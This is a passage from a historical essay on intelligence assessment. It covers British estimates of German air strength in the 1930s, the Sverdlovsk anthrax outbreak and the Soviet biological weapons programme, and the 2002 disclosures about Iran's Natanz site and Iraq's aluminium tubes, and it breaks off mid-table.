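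Baldwin replied that Germany was creating an air force and had between 600 and 1,000 military aircraft in total. He said its real strength was less than half of Britain's strength in Europe, and that Britain would still have a margin of nearly 50% a year later. The Air Ministry had reached the "less than half" estimate by taking the upper figure of 1,000 and assuming that Germany kept reserves on the British scale. That left about 250 German first-line aircraft against 560 in Britain. Comparing Germany's total of 1,000 with Britain's 560 first-line aircraft would have made Germany look nearly twice as strong. Baldwin warned the House against that mistake and blamed it for much of the confusion in the press.

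The table sets out the competing estimates of German strength.

| | First-line, 1934 | All military aircraft, 1934 | First-line, spring 1935 | All military aircraft, spring 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Ministry | about 250 (November) | 600 to 1,000 (November) | fewer than 800 | about 1,375 |
| Foreign Office | no figure | 600 (March) | 800 to 850 | no figure |
| Churchill | about 375 (July) | no figure | 600 to 1,200 | no figure |
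| Established after the war | about 140 (December) | 565 to 584 (December) | unknown | probably under 1,000 |

In July 1934 Churchill said, without giving a number, that the German force was two-thirds as strong as Britain's home defence force, which had 564 first-line aircraft. The Foreign Office's 600 probably came from the Air Ministry. For 1935, the Air Ministry accepted the German government's own figure. The post-war figure of 140 is inferred from 22 squadrons that existed mostly on paper and had six or seven aircraft each. Purves dates those squadrons, and the total of 565, to the end of 1935, but this seems to be a mistake for 1934, since German factories built 840 military aircraft in 1934 alone. The total of 584 comes from ibiblio's *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, a chapter of the official history of the Royal Air Force (RAF).

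The Air Ministry's estimates of current German strength were the most accurate, and even they were a little high. Churchill's July estimate was more than twice the real number. His forecasts are harder to judge. In July 1934 he expected Germany to be clearly stronger than Britain some time in 1938, and in November he brought the date forward by two years or more. Germany overtook Britain in the summer of 1937, so his first forecast was slightly too late and his second too early. Morton gave him some support in another letter at the Churchill Archives Centre, dated September 1935. He estimated that the two countries had about the same number of military aircraft at home, but that all the German ones were new.

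Observers never agreed on how to count German aircraft. In the autumn of 1936 the Air Ministry credited Germany with 1,100 first-line aircraft, which matched the figure in a confidential German statement. Newspaper estimates that year ranged from 800 in The Times, which Purves thinks was the most accurate, to an Observer forecast of 3,000 by December. In January 1937 Churchill argued for 1,800, based on 150 German squadrons of twelve aircraft each. The government excluded the three aircraft in each squadron that the Germans held in reserve. Doing the same would have reduced Churchill's total to 1,350.

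### Berthold Jacob

Governments could not use evidence from secret sources in public. In August 1933 France sent Britain a dossier on German rearmament and asked for comments. The War Office agreed with about 90% of it, but the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, avoided answering for months because he feared wrecking the disarmament talks. When the French pressed him in December, he added that Britain's evidence was not the kind it would be willing to offer as proof. Burns and Urquidi count this among the reasons why nobody enforced the treaty.

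Journalists could publish what they found, at some risk. Berthold Jacob, a German Jewish writer and pacifist, wrote about the army's secret rearmament in the 1920s. The courts tried him for treason several times, and he spent nine months imprisoned in a fortress. He left Germany in the summer of 1932 and ran a press service from Strasbourg, France. According to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Berthold Jacob*, he stepped up his disclosures about war preparations after Hitler came to power.

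In March 1935 Hans Wesemann, a journalist whom Jacob took for a friend, lured him to Basel in Switzerland. Agents of the Gestapo, the German secret police, then drove him over the border. The German government told Switzerland that its officials had played no part. It also refused to release Jacob, calling him a traitor of the worst kind, as Papers Past's *Germany's Refusal* reports. The Swiss had overwhelming evidence of German involvement, according to an April 1935 letter summarized in *Wesemann, Hans*, an entry in Dodis, Switzerland's collection of diplomatic documents. They threatened to take the matter to the World Court in The Hague, and Germany handed Jacob back that September. Switzerland promptly expelled him. A Basel court sentenced Wesemann to three years in prison in 1936.

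Jacob is best known for a story about his interrogation. According to the story, he had published the structure of the new German army, including its units and the names of their commanders, and the Gestapo demanded to know who had betrayed the information. Jacob replied that he had pieced it together from items in German newspapers, such as wedding announcements and death notices. His interrogators checked and found that he was right.

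The method is believable. A death notice that mentions a general at a funeral and the division he commands reveals that the division exists and who leads it, and a patient reader could collect hundreds of these. But the conversation comes from later retellings, and evidence from the time suggests that Jacob did not work from newspapers alone. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Swiss arrest Nazi suspect in kidnaping*, published that March, says that friends in Germany constantly sent him information, that he always carried a notebook, and that the police arrested all these friends the day after he vanished. Jacob's account of his questioning was much grimmer than the retellings. He told the Basel court that the Gestapo had kept him in chains for sixteen days and interrogated him ruthlessly, according to the agency's *Nazi kidnaper gets 3 year jail term must pay damages*. He probably combined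 published notices with private informants, as most good analysts of Germany did.

### The announcement and the claim of parity

Jacob disappeared on Saturday, 9 March 1935, the same day that Germany announced that it had an air force. Hitler had waited to announce it because he feared that France would respond to an open violation of the Versailles treaty by occupying the Saar, a coal region that the League of Nations had governed since the war. The Saar voted in January to rejoin Germany and did so on 1 March. After that, Hitler no longer needed to hide his rearmament and began to exaggerate it.

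The announcement confirmed that the air force existed but not how large it was. It caused little stir in Britain, where ministers and newspaper readers had long known it was coming. The uproar came a fortnight later, when Hitler told Simon and his colleague Anthony Eden, who were in Berlin to discuss an air pact, that Germany had already reached parity with Britain in the air and was aiming for parity with France. He showed them a diagram that gave Britain 2,100 aircraft, including reserves. German officials later explained to the air attaché that Hitler had meant a first-line strength of 800 to 850. Vansittart leaked Hitler's claim to the newspapers without the government's permission.

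No German record of air strength for March 1935 has turned up, but the history on ibiblio gives figures for checking Hitler's claim of parity with Britain. Germany had 584 operational aircraft in December 1934, and its factories were building about 200 aircraft of all kinds a month. If all of them had been warplanes, the total by late March would have been about 1,200. Many were trainers, so the history estimates a maximum of 1,000. The RAF had at least 3,000 operational aircraft, including reserves. Germany had parity only if its total was compared with Britain's first-line strength, which left out reserves. According to the history, Hitler more likely confused the two measures than simply lied.

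The Air Ministry called Germany's claim of air parity hollow, but the Foreign Office generally believed it. On 10 April Simon wrote to the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, that he could see "no likely motive" for the German Air Ministry to exaggerate. Germany had at least two motives. It had just openly broken a treaty, and its air force was too weak to protect it if Britain and France acted, which they were less likely to do if that force looked strong. Hitler was also negotiating over air limits, and claiming parity let him offer to stop there as a concession, as he did in a speech on 21 May.

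Simon's reasoning can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, here with invented percentages. Suppose Hitler was 90% likely to claim parity if he had it. If he was only 5% likely to claim it when he didn't, the ratio was 18 and the claim was strong evidence. If he was 60% likely to claim it anyway, the ratio was 1.5 and the claim was very weak evidence. Simon assumed something like the first case, even though the German government had spent two years denying that it had an air force at all.

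The Foreign Office did have one good reason for alarm, which was the rate of German aircraft production. It estimated that factories were building at least 200 aircraft a month, and very probably more. The average for 1935 turned out to be 265. The Air Ministry was right about the squadrons but had badly underestimated how quickly production could grow.

### Baldwin's correction

On 22 May 1935 Baldwin told the Commons that he still stood by his November figure for German aircraft, but of his estimate of the future he said, "There I was completely wrong." He said that neither he nor his advisers had known how fast German production was speeding up, and that they had heard rumours but his only facts came from Hitler himself.

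The RAF history argues that Baldwin had no need to apologise, because his forecast had applied only if Germany did not accelerate its programme, and Germany had started a new one in January 1935. But Purves points out that the Air Ministry had revised its estimate in the autumn of 1934 and already expected Germany to have 1,300 first-line aircraft by October 1936. Baldwin's November speech took no account of this. His wording was defensible, but his forecast was not much use because it assumed no acceleration when Germany was already known to be accelerating.

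Hitler's claim affected British policy. The Air Staff insisted, correctly, that the RAF was still considerably stronger, but the cabinet preferred to believe Hitler and decided to build the home air force up to 1,512 first-line aircraft by March 1937, two years sooner than the Air Staff had proposed. In that respect the boast backfired on Germany. But ministers also based their target on Hitler's stated aim of matching France, which they expected to have about 1,500 first-line aircraft. In his speech of 21 May, Hitler repeated that Germany would stop at parity with the other western powers. Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1935) records that Baldwin told the House the next day that this confirmed the basis of Britain's air plans.

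Hitler had overstated his current air strength and understated his plans, and the British government believed him both times. The second claim was much further from the truth. In September 1939 Germany had 3,609 first-line aircraft, while Britain had 1,476 at home and 435 overseas. Germany understated its plans again in early 1937, when it showed a visiting British air mission a plan for 1,755 first-line aircraft by September 1938, 19 more than Britain's own planned total for that date. In April Vansittart's informants reported that a far larger programme had replaced that plan. By October the Air Ministry was forecasting that Germany would have 3,240 first-line aircraft by the end of 1939.

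Historians disagree about how well intelligence served Britain in these years. Purves concludes that the government and the public were well informed about most aspects of German rearmament. Wark (2010) argues in *The Ultimate Enemy* that faulty intelligence assessments were crucial in shaping appeasement, the policy of making concessions to Hitler to avoid war. These views conflict less than they seem to, because British officials counted existing aircraft fairly well but, until 1937, were too ready to assume that Germany would stop at a reasonable number.

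Overestimates could do as much harm as underestimates. In February 1934 Marshal Philippe Pétain told the French government that Germany had 840,000 trained men, a figure that included the Nazi party's part-time paramilitaries. Burns and Urquidi think that, partly because of such counts, the French did not realise how superior their own army was in March 1936, when German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland and France did not resist.

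### Hitler's earlier words as a warning

Hitler had published his aims in *Mein Kampf* in the mid-1920s, years before he came to power. Some readers took the book seriously from the start. In April 1933, less than three months after he took office, the British ambassador in Berlin reported that the new government had to rearm and, "as Hitler explains in his memoirs", lull its opponents into such a coma that it could fight them one at a time. In February 1934 a member of parliament named Cocks reminded the Commons that Hitler had long ago declared that he intended to tear up the Treaty of Versailles.

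There is a strong case for treating Nazi leaders' writings and speeches as a warning. Outsiders could learn the purpose of the buildup from Hitler and his lieutenants, who spoke openly of uniting all Germans in one state and, more vaguely, of expanding to the east. From these statements, British diplomats and correspondents named Austria as the first target and Poland as another. Hitler annexed Austria in 1938 and invaded Poland in 1939.

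The same words were almost no help with dates or numbers. Sir Eric Phipps, the next ambassador, thought Germany would not be ready for war until 1944 or later. The War Office said "several years". After talks with French officers, a British attaché in Paris had 1938 in mind, and one member of parliament picked 1937. Even observers who expected a Nazi coup in Austria were surprised when it came in July 1934. Many also believed that economic trouble would slow rearmament, or that cautious generals would restrain Hitler, and *Mein Kampf* could not have settled either point. Its text was the same in 1933 as in 1939. The text was equally probable whether Germany was planning 1,500 aircraft or 3,600, so its likelihood ratio on that question was 1.

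Hitler's later statements also suggested peaceful aims. He signed a non-aggression pact with Poland in January 1934, and he usually offered peace each time he breached the treaty. Professional diplomats mostly disbelieved these assurances, while newspaper editorials welcomed them with varying degrees of hope. The diplomats had the better argument. Hitler had no foreign governments to placate when he wrote Mein Kampf, but in 1934 and 1935 he badly needed time to rearm and would have offered peace whether or not he meant it.

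## Soviet biological weapons, 1979 to 1992

Much of the Soviet biological weapons programme looked like medical work, so outsiders had almost nothing to count, whereas British attachés in Berlin could at least count aircraft.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. The treaty bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it allows defensive work such as making vaccines and provides for no inspections. In testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) said that the Soviet Union had decided at the end of 1971, a few months before signing, to expand its programme massively. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. Some belonged to the defence, agriculture and health ministries, and others to Biopreparat, a new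 and supposedly civilian organisation.

Biopreparat also made a wide range of civilian products, which helped to hide its weapons work. It had 25,000 employees in the 1980s, according to Leitenberg's *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (1996), but no available figures showed how many worked on weapons. NTI, an American non-profit organisation, estimates in its *Russia Biological Overview* that the whole programme had around 65,000 people. In late 1994, nearly three years after Russia first acknowledged the programme, US defence intelligence was still giving a range of 6,500 to 25,000.

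Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected to the United States, described the decision in his 1985 memoirs. He wrote that the military opposed any international control but told the political leaders to go ahead and sign, since without inspections "who would know anyway?"

### Why satellites and purchase records could not settle its purpose

A plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. US intelligence said in a 1963 estimate, quoted by Leitenberg, that it had found no Soviet biological weapons factory, but that existing vaccine plants could supply the material in quantity. Because the difference lay largely in how people used the equipment, as it does with software, a satellite image of such a plant would look the same in either case, and its owners could explain most of their purchases as medical supplies.

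The Soviet Union also kept much of its wartime production capacity idle, so that capacity produced nothing for anyone to detect. At least seven or eight plants stood ready to start production if a major war seemed likely, and some of the equipment was mothballed inside working biochemical factories.

American and British intelligence nevertheless suspected several military sites, including Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 km east of Moscow. The American press had reported some of these suspicions before 1979.

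### The deaths in Sverdlovsk and the émigré press

Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock. People catch it by handling or eating infected animals, or by breathing in the spores. In April and May 1979 it killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk.

The first public reports came from Possev, a Russian-language magazine that an anti-Soviet émigré group published in Frankfurt. *Russian germ war fiasco* (Medvedev, 1980), a New Scientist article by a Russian biochemist working in London, traced how the story spread. In October 1979 Possev reported that several thousand people had died of a mysterious disease in Novosibirsk, which was the wrong city. The British magazine Now! made this a cover story and named two scientists as heads of the secret institute responsible. Medvedev recognised both names. The men worked at an open research centre with many foreign visitors and often travelled abroad.

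Possev's second report, in January 1980, got the city, month and disease right. It blamed an explosion at "military settlement number 19" and described a north wind carrying the bacteria over the village of Kashino. The West German tabloid Bild Zeitung ran the story in February and added that the site made bacteriological bombs. The journal Nature followed in March. Neither named Possev, so readers could mistake one anonymous source for three separate ones.

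The death tolls varied enormously:

| Source | Date | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Possev, first report (wrong city) | October 1979 | several thousand |
| Émigré informant, in a secret CIA report | October 1979 | 40 to 60 |
| Possev, second report | January 1980 | about 1,000 |
| The Sunday Times, from émigrés in Israel | by July 1980 | 300 |
| US Air Force summary | about September 1980 | 200 to 2,000 |
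| Soviet physicians | 1988 | 64 |
| Russian government's compensation list | 1992 | 68 |

The CIA's informant was the most accurate of the early sources, but the public did not see the informant's report for years. It is among the declassified papers that Wampler and Blanton (2001) collected in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*. Possev's figure was about fifteen times too high, but its details about the place were far more accurate. Investigators in the 1990s confirmed the north wind and an outbreak among animals at Kashino. Someone inventing a disaster would have been unlikely to get both right.

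After these reports appeared, US analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and learned that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had visited the city. The roadblocks were weak evidence, since Soviet doctors later explained that they were there to stop uninspected meat, and such meat was in fact confiscated and burned there. Ustinov's visit was more suspicious, because a defence minister has little reason to get involved in a case of contaminated meat.

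### The tainted-meat account

In March 1980 the US embassy in Moscow asked for an explanation. The Soviet foreign ministry replied that people had caught anthrax by eating illegally sold meat after a natural outbreak among livestock. The US government rejected this. Its analysts concluded that Compound 19 had accidentally released spores into the air, and that contaminated meat had caused some of the later deaths.

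The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review its evidence. He was sceptical. Most of the reports were second-hand, and none showed signs of the intestinal anthrax that the government's own theory required. Donald Ellis, an American scientist, had also worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April to mid-May 1979 without noticing anything unusual, but this should have counted for very little. The disease killed about one resident in 18,000, so a foreign visitor could easily have missed it whatever the cause.

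Meselson asked repeatedly for more information, and in August 1986 he met four of the Soviet doctors in Moscow. In April 1988, three Soviet doctors came to the United States and presented their account to more than 200 scientists and arms-control specialists. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 skin, and attributed the outbreak to a 29-ton batch of badly sterilised bone meal that farmers had fed to their animals. They also showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines.

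In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson (1988) called this account "plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. He also asked for more evidence and proposed that the Soviet Union open the military site to foreign scientists. The CIA was not persuaded, and in a secret report that May it criticised parts of the story that seemed invented to fit the facts, such as the claim that more men had died because the head of the household got the largest portion of meat.

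Experiments on monkeys in the 1950s had shown that anthrax spores could survive in the lungs for many weeks before causing illness, but few people remembered this. Scientists believed that people fell ill within about six days of inhaling spores, so both sides were misled when new cases kept appearing for six weeks. Medvedev took this as a strong argument against a single cloud of spores. US analysts still believed there had been a cloud, but attributed the later cases to contaminated meat.

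### The evidence that changed Meselson's mind

Meselson finally took a team to Sverdlovsk in June 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, still had preserved tissue from 42 of the dead. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reports that the pathologists and two members of his team found bleeding in the chest lymph nodes in all 42 cases, which is typical of inhaled anthrax. Only nine had bleeding in the lymph nodes of the gut. Most also had damaged intestines, but the infection could have reached them through the blood. The photographs from 1988 could therefore have been genuine but misleading about the cause.

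To trace where the victims had been, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, started with a government list of 68 dead, compiled to compensate their families. They checked it against gravestones, pathologists' notes and surviving hospital lists. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their relatives, to find out where each patient had worked and spent the days before falling ill.

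The researchers knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients. They mapped where these people had probably been during the day in the first week of April, and 57 were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked elsewhere but lived in the strip. Mapping those three at their homes slightly favours the theory, but 57 out of 66 would have been striking without them. A map of home addresses alone would have blurred the pattern, because some of the victims lived well outside the strip.

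Five victims helped establish the date. They lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes at a base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday, 2 April, and the five went home each evening. The first known patient fell ill on 4 April. City airport records showed that from 2 to 4 April the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, for most of the day. It seldom blew that way again that month. Livestock had also died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km away.

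Bad meat could have caused clusters of cases, but it is very hard to see why they would line up with the wind. Meselson told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the result was "definitive proof". The US government had been right about the airborne leak, but not about everything. A CIA memorandum from about 1980 cited the almost exclusive use of military forces against the outbreak as evidence of a weapons accident, but Meselson and colleagues found that soldiers had played little or no part in the medical response.

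The study did not establish what work was done at Compound 19. It estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram had been released, depending on how dangerous very small doses are. In 1986 US defence intelligence had estimated up to 10 kg, at least 10,000 times as much. William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons programme, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's estimate. The amount mattered because a gram might have escaped from a laboratory doing permitted defensive research, while kilograms would almost certainly mean production. People who had worked in the Soviet programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter at an anthrax production plant. That supports the American view of the site's purpose but does not settle how much was released, because a production plant could also have leaked a small amount.

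### Yellow rain

Meselson had another reason to distrust the American case. In 1981 the US government accused the Soviet Union of helping its allies attack people in Southeast Asia with poisons made from fungi. Witnesses described a "yellow rain" and handed over leaves and other samples with yellow spots. An intelligence estimate of February 1982 concluded that thousands of people had died in Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam since 1976.

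The evidence proved unreliable when examined. Meselson summarised the tests in a United Nations newsletter that de Jonge Oudraat (1991) introduced in *Note from the Editor*. Laboratories working for the American, British and Swedish militaries, among others, could not confirm the first reports of toxins. Microscopy showed that the yellow material was full of pollen, and no properly examined sample proved to be anything other than honey bee droppings, which sometimes fall in showers when a swarm flies over. A US government team that worked from Thailand between 1983 and 1985 also came to doubt the witnesses who described lethal attacks.

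The US government did not withdraw the charge. In a February 1991 report to Congress, President George Bush cited a 1987 finding that there was no basis for changing the conclusion. He also repeated the accusation about Sverdlovsk, which was correct.

The accusations about Sverdlovsk and yellow rain rested on different evidence, though it was reasonable to trust the US government less after yellow rain. Anthrax had certainly killed people in Sverdlovsk, next to a military laboratory, and the only question was how they had caught it. It was doubtful that any yellow rain attacks had happened at all.

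After President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, the FBI and the US Army also tried to create a false alarm, using a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in 1971, and the messages stopped that year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a 2012 book that Leitenberg co-wrote, suggests that the deception may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. In his 2014 testimony, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to break the treaty.

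### The defectors and the denials

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He told British officials that the programme was far larger than they had thought and that its scientists were using genetic engineering to make new weapons. As an insider, he could explain what the buildings were for, which years of outside observation had not settled. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, recalled in the same 2002 yearbook as Rissanen (2002) that Western governments already had an impressive catalogue of intelligence, but needed Pasechnik's evidence to make the case credible enough for presidents and prime ministers to act.

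*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reproduces an internal Soviet memorandum from December 1989 that records a decision to keep attributing the Sverdlovsk outbreak to natural causes. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that the matter was under investigation and exchanging some information with it. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict all earlier Soviet denials, and the foreign ministry backed down. The British and American ambassadors protested formally on 14 May. On 1 August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went to meet his American counterpart with talking points that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons".

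The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also repeatedly denied the illegal programme. Leitenberg found that Gorbachev knew of it, although military officials habitually lied to him about it too.

British and American experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Months of negotiation over access had given the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, near Moscow, their hosts kept them out of parts of the main research building. The visitors still left more suspicious than when they arrived.

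Official disclosure came in January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved. Under American pressure, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, referred in a speech to "a lag in implementing" the treaty. Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the 1979 outbreak, was more direct in May, when he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted that military work caused it.

Possev's second report therefore preceded official disclosure by twelve years, at least on the existence of a secret weapons site. Shevchenko's memoirs preceded it by about seven years on the programme's existence and the decision to cheat. The public had much less warning of the programme's size, because the governments that received Pasechnik's information at first kept it quiet.

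Ken Alibek, the deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States in the autumn of 1992, according to a presentation at the University of Maryland (2013). Russia had already admitted the violation by then, so he could not add to the lead time. He knew more than Pasechnik about how the whole system worked, and he warned that parts of it were still running. But NTI notes that outside experts have challenged his claim that the Red Army used a biological weapon against German troops in 1942.

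Sources still disagree about the programme's purpose. NTI describes a plan to use biological weapons alongside nuclear ones against American cities. Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for long-range missiles, and the known delivery systems could reach no part of the continental United States except Alaska. He concludes that the targets must have been Europe and China.

### What the declarations left out

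At a conference in 1986, members of the treaty agreed to exchange yearly declarations about certain kinds of biological research sites. The Soviet ambassador said at the conference that his country had no biological weapons and did no research to produce them.

The first Soviet declaration, dated 13 October 1987, listed five laboratories under the defence ministry but left out Biopreparat's institutes. It described the Sverdlovsk laboratory, one of the five, as studying how diseases of military importance spread but holding no pathogens. The Soviet declaration of 1989 and Pasechnik, later that year, revealed some of the Biopreparat network, but in February 1991 Bush reported that suspected sites were still missing.

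These declarations were useful mainly for showing where laboratories were. They confirmed that a military biological laboratory existed in Sverdlovsk, which gave foreigners a specific place to ask about. They were nearly useless as evidence of purpose, because a country with a defensive programme and a country hiding an offensive one would both have declared defensive laboratories. A missing entry did not prove cheating either. Rissanen cites diplomatic sources who said the United States had left some of its own biodefence work out of its declarations.

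In 1992 members also had to describe their past offensive programmes. Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had had one, and in September its deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, said it had run since 1946. Leitenberg traces it to 1928. General Anatoly Kuntsevich, whom Yeltsin had put in charge of ending the programme, conceded "clear violations" but denied there had been any stockpiles. But Politburo papers show that Soviet leaders had been discussing how to destroy the stockpiles since 1986. American officials complained that Russia's 1992 declaration revealed less in some respects than the Soviet one of 1988.

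The defence ministry did not accept even this partial admission. After Yeltsin spoke, the general staff's directorate for biological defence still insisted that all work on biological weapons had stopped in 1975. Russia promised in September 1992 to negotiate visits to its military laboratories, but the talks collapsed in 1996. The three main laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors in 2014.

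## Iran and Iraq in 2002

In the late summer of 2002, the American public heard two claims of secret nuclear work. On 14 August an Iranian exile group announced in Washington that Iran was building two hidden nuclear sites, and it was largely right. On 8 September the New York Times reported that Iraq had been trying to buy parts for machines that enrich uranium, but its sources, who were US government officials, were wrong.

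Both cases concerned gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a narrow cylinder, called a rotor, so fast that the slightly heavier molecules drift towards the wall. Operators can then draw off the lighter ones, which contain the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Each machine separates very little, so a plant needs thousands.

### What the exiles announced

The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) is closely tied to the People's Mojahedin, an opposition movement that the United States then classed as a terrorist organisation. Listeners had good reason to be wary of the NCRI because it wanted to bring down the Iranian government, but its announcement was unusually specific. In *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, Jafarzadeh (2002) placed one site beside the old road from Kashan to Natanz, across from the village of Deh-Zireh.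 He named two construction companies that had been working there for two years, supposedly on a project to hold back the desert, and gave the Tehran street address of a front company he called Kala-Electric. The second site, near Arak, was a plant for making heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. Such reactors can also produce plutonium for weapons.

The group's main mistake was about the purpose of Natanz, and it led them to understate their discovery. Their prepared remarks did not say what the plant would make, but according to Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002), a news report published the next day, NCRI officials described it as a nuclear fuel production plant and research laboratory. It was actually an enrichment plant, which is far more sensitive because it can also make material for a bomb.

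Jafarzadeh overstated other things. He said that Iran would be able to test a nuclear weapon within the next several years, and that it produced and stored more biological weapons than almost any other country in the region. No nuclear test followed. A listener in August could not easily have told which parts of the speech to believe, but could at least have looked for the building site.

### From a press conference to an inspection

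The US State Department refused to comment on the day of the announcement, saying the matter involved intelligence, the Arms Control Association reported. The Institute for Science and International Security, a small Washington research group, went looking for the sites. On 12 December, Albright and Hinderstein (2002) announced in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* that they had used the exiles' information to find both sites and had bought commercial satellite images of them. According to a later account on Iran Watch, the directions were crude but good enough to find a picture of Natanz, taken on 16 September, in an imaging company's archive.

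The Arak image showed what appeared to be a heavy water plant under construction. Albright and Hinderstein thought the Natanz site was unlikely to be a fuel factory, and their best guess was a centrifuge plant. They drew on confidential sources as well as the photograph, so some of their information may have come from governments. The photograph was still strong evidence for the exiles' basic claim. If the NCRI had made up the story, a large, partly underground complex would have been very unlikely to turn up in the right stretch of desert.

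Mohamed ElBaradei, director of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, asked an Iranian vice-president about both sites in September 2002. He arranged a visit for October, but it was postponed to 21 and 22 February 2003. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) records that Iran first declared two enrichment plants at Natanz during that visit. The smaller was a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, with more than 100 casings already in place. The larger was to hold over 50,000. A US official quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *More on NCRI and Iran* (2006) said the inspectors were "taken aback" by how advanced the work was.

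Iran's president, Mohammad Khatami, acknowledged the Natanz plant in a television speech on 9 February 2003, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The exiles had revealed the plant's existence almost six months earlier, but it was publicly identified as a centrifuge plant only two months before the speech. An earlier Iranian statement could also count as the official disclosure. After the satellite pictures came out in December 2002, Iran insisted that it had kept the IAEA fully informed about the new facilities, according to the Acronym Institute. Measured to that statement, the exiles' lead time would be about four months.

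Building in secret did not necessarily break Iran's agreement with the IAEA. Under the rules at the time, Iran had to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and it did not have to declare a heavy water plant at all. Inspectors first found less visible violations. Iran had imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds in 1991 without reporting them, and it had not declared where it processed them. The front company from the press conference, which the IAEA calls Kalaye Electric, had a workshop that had made centrifuge parts. Iran at first kept inspectors out. When they got full access again that August, walls were gone and much of the site had been repainted, but their samples still contained traces of uranium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*.

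None of this established why Iran wanted enriched uranium. Khatami said it was for power stations, but the plant, like Argentina's at Pilcaniyeu, could enrich uranium for either reactors or weapons.

### Who told the exiles?

The NCRI presented its findings as its own research, done with help from the People's Mojahedin inside Iran. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, rejected that account in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). He relied mainly on Mark Hibbs, a reporter for a nuclear trade newsletter. Hibbs wrote in December 2002 that US agencies had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, and that the IAEA had received the exact coordinates about six months earlier, before the press conference. Lewis believed that someone then leaked the story to the NCRI, which got the details wrong. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside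 Iran* describes a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence was the source.

However, Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, said in a 2004 speech that members of the opposition had travelled around Natanz, got close to the site, taken pictures and collected information by telephone. He also blamed satellites and one or two spies in Iran's nuclear agency. Rouhani had little reason to give the exiles undeserved credit, though it may have suited him to blame traitors.

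The exiles might have called the enrichment plant a fuel plant because they were repeating a half-understood leak, or because they were watching from the road and could see the digging but not the machines. A mixture of leaks and observation seems most likely. The lead time is the same in either case, because US agencies had not told the public. But if the exiles were repeating US intelligence, their announcement did not corroborate the American suspicions, and the two should be counted as one piece of evidence.

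### What Iraq bought

In 2000 Iraq's military procurement agency secretly asked a Baghdad trader to obtain 60,000 tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy. According to *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003), the trader went to a company in Jordan, whose owner searched the internet for manufacturers and chose an Australian supplier at about $15 a tube. The supplier was partly owned by the Australian arm of a Chinese factory's agent. When it asked what the tubes were for, the Jordanian company said that a Canadian firm would turn them into car parts.

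US and Australian intelligence found out about Iraq's order for high-strength tubes, and Jordan seized the first shipment of about 2,000 after it left Hong Kong in May 2001. Iraq tried again through other traders. The order was illegal whatever the tubes were for, because UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing tubes that strong without supervision.

### Rotor or rocket

The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuge rotors. Rotors need strong material, and some early designs had used aluminium, including one Iraq had experimented with in the 1980s. The order was enormous, which suggested mass production, and the specifications seemed too exact for a cheap, single-use rocket. An army centre with expertise in conventional weapons also told the CIA that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies. The agency's leading advocate of the centrifuge view, whom newspapers identified only as Joe,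 had worked in the American centrifuge programme.

Experts at the Department of Energy, which knew more about centrifuges than any other part of the US government, thought the tubes were much more likely to be casings for the Nasser 81, an artillery rocket Iraq had copied from an Italian model. The table compares the tubes with the alternatives, using Albright's figures.

| | Length | Outer diameter | Wall thickness |
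|---|---|---|---|
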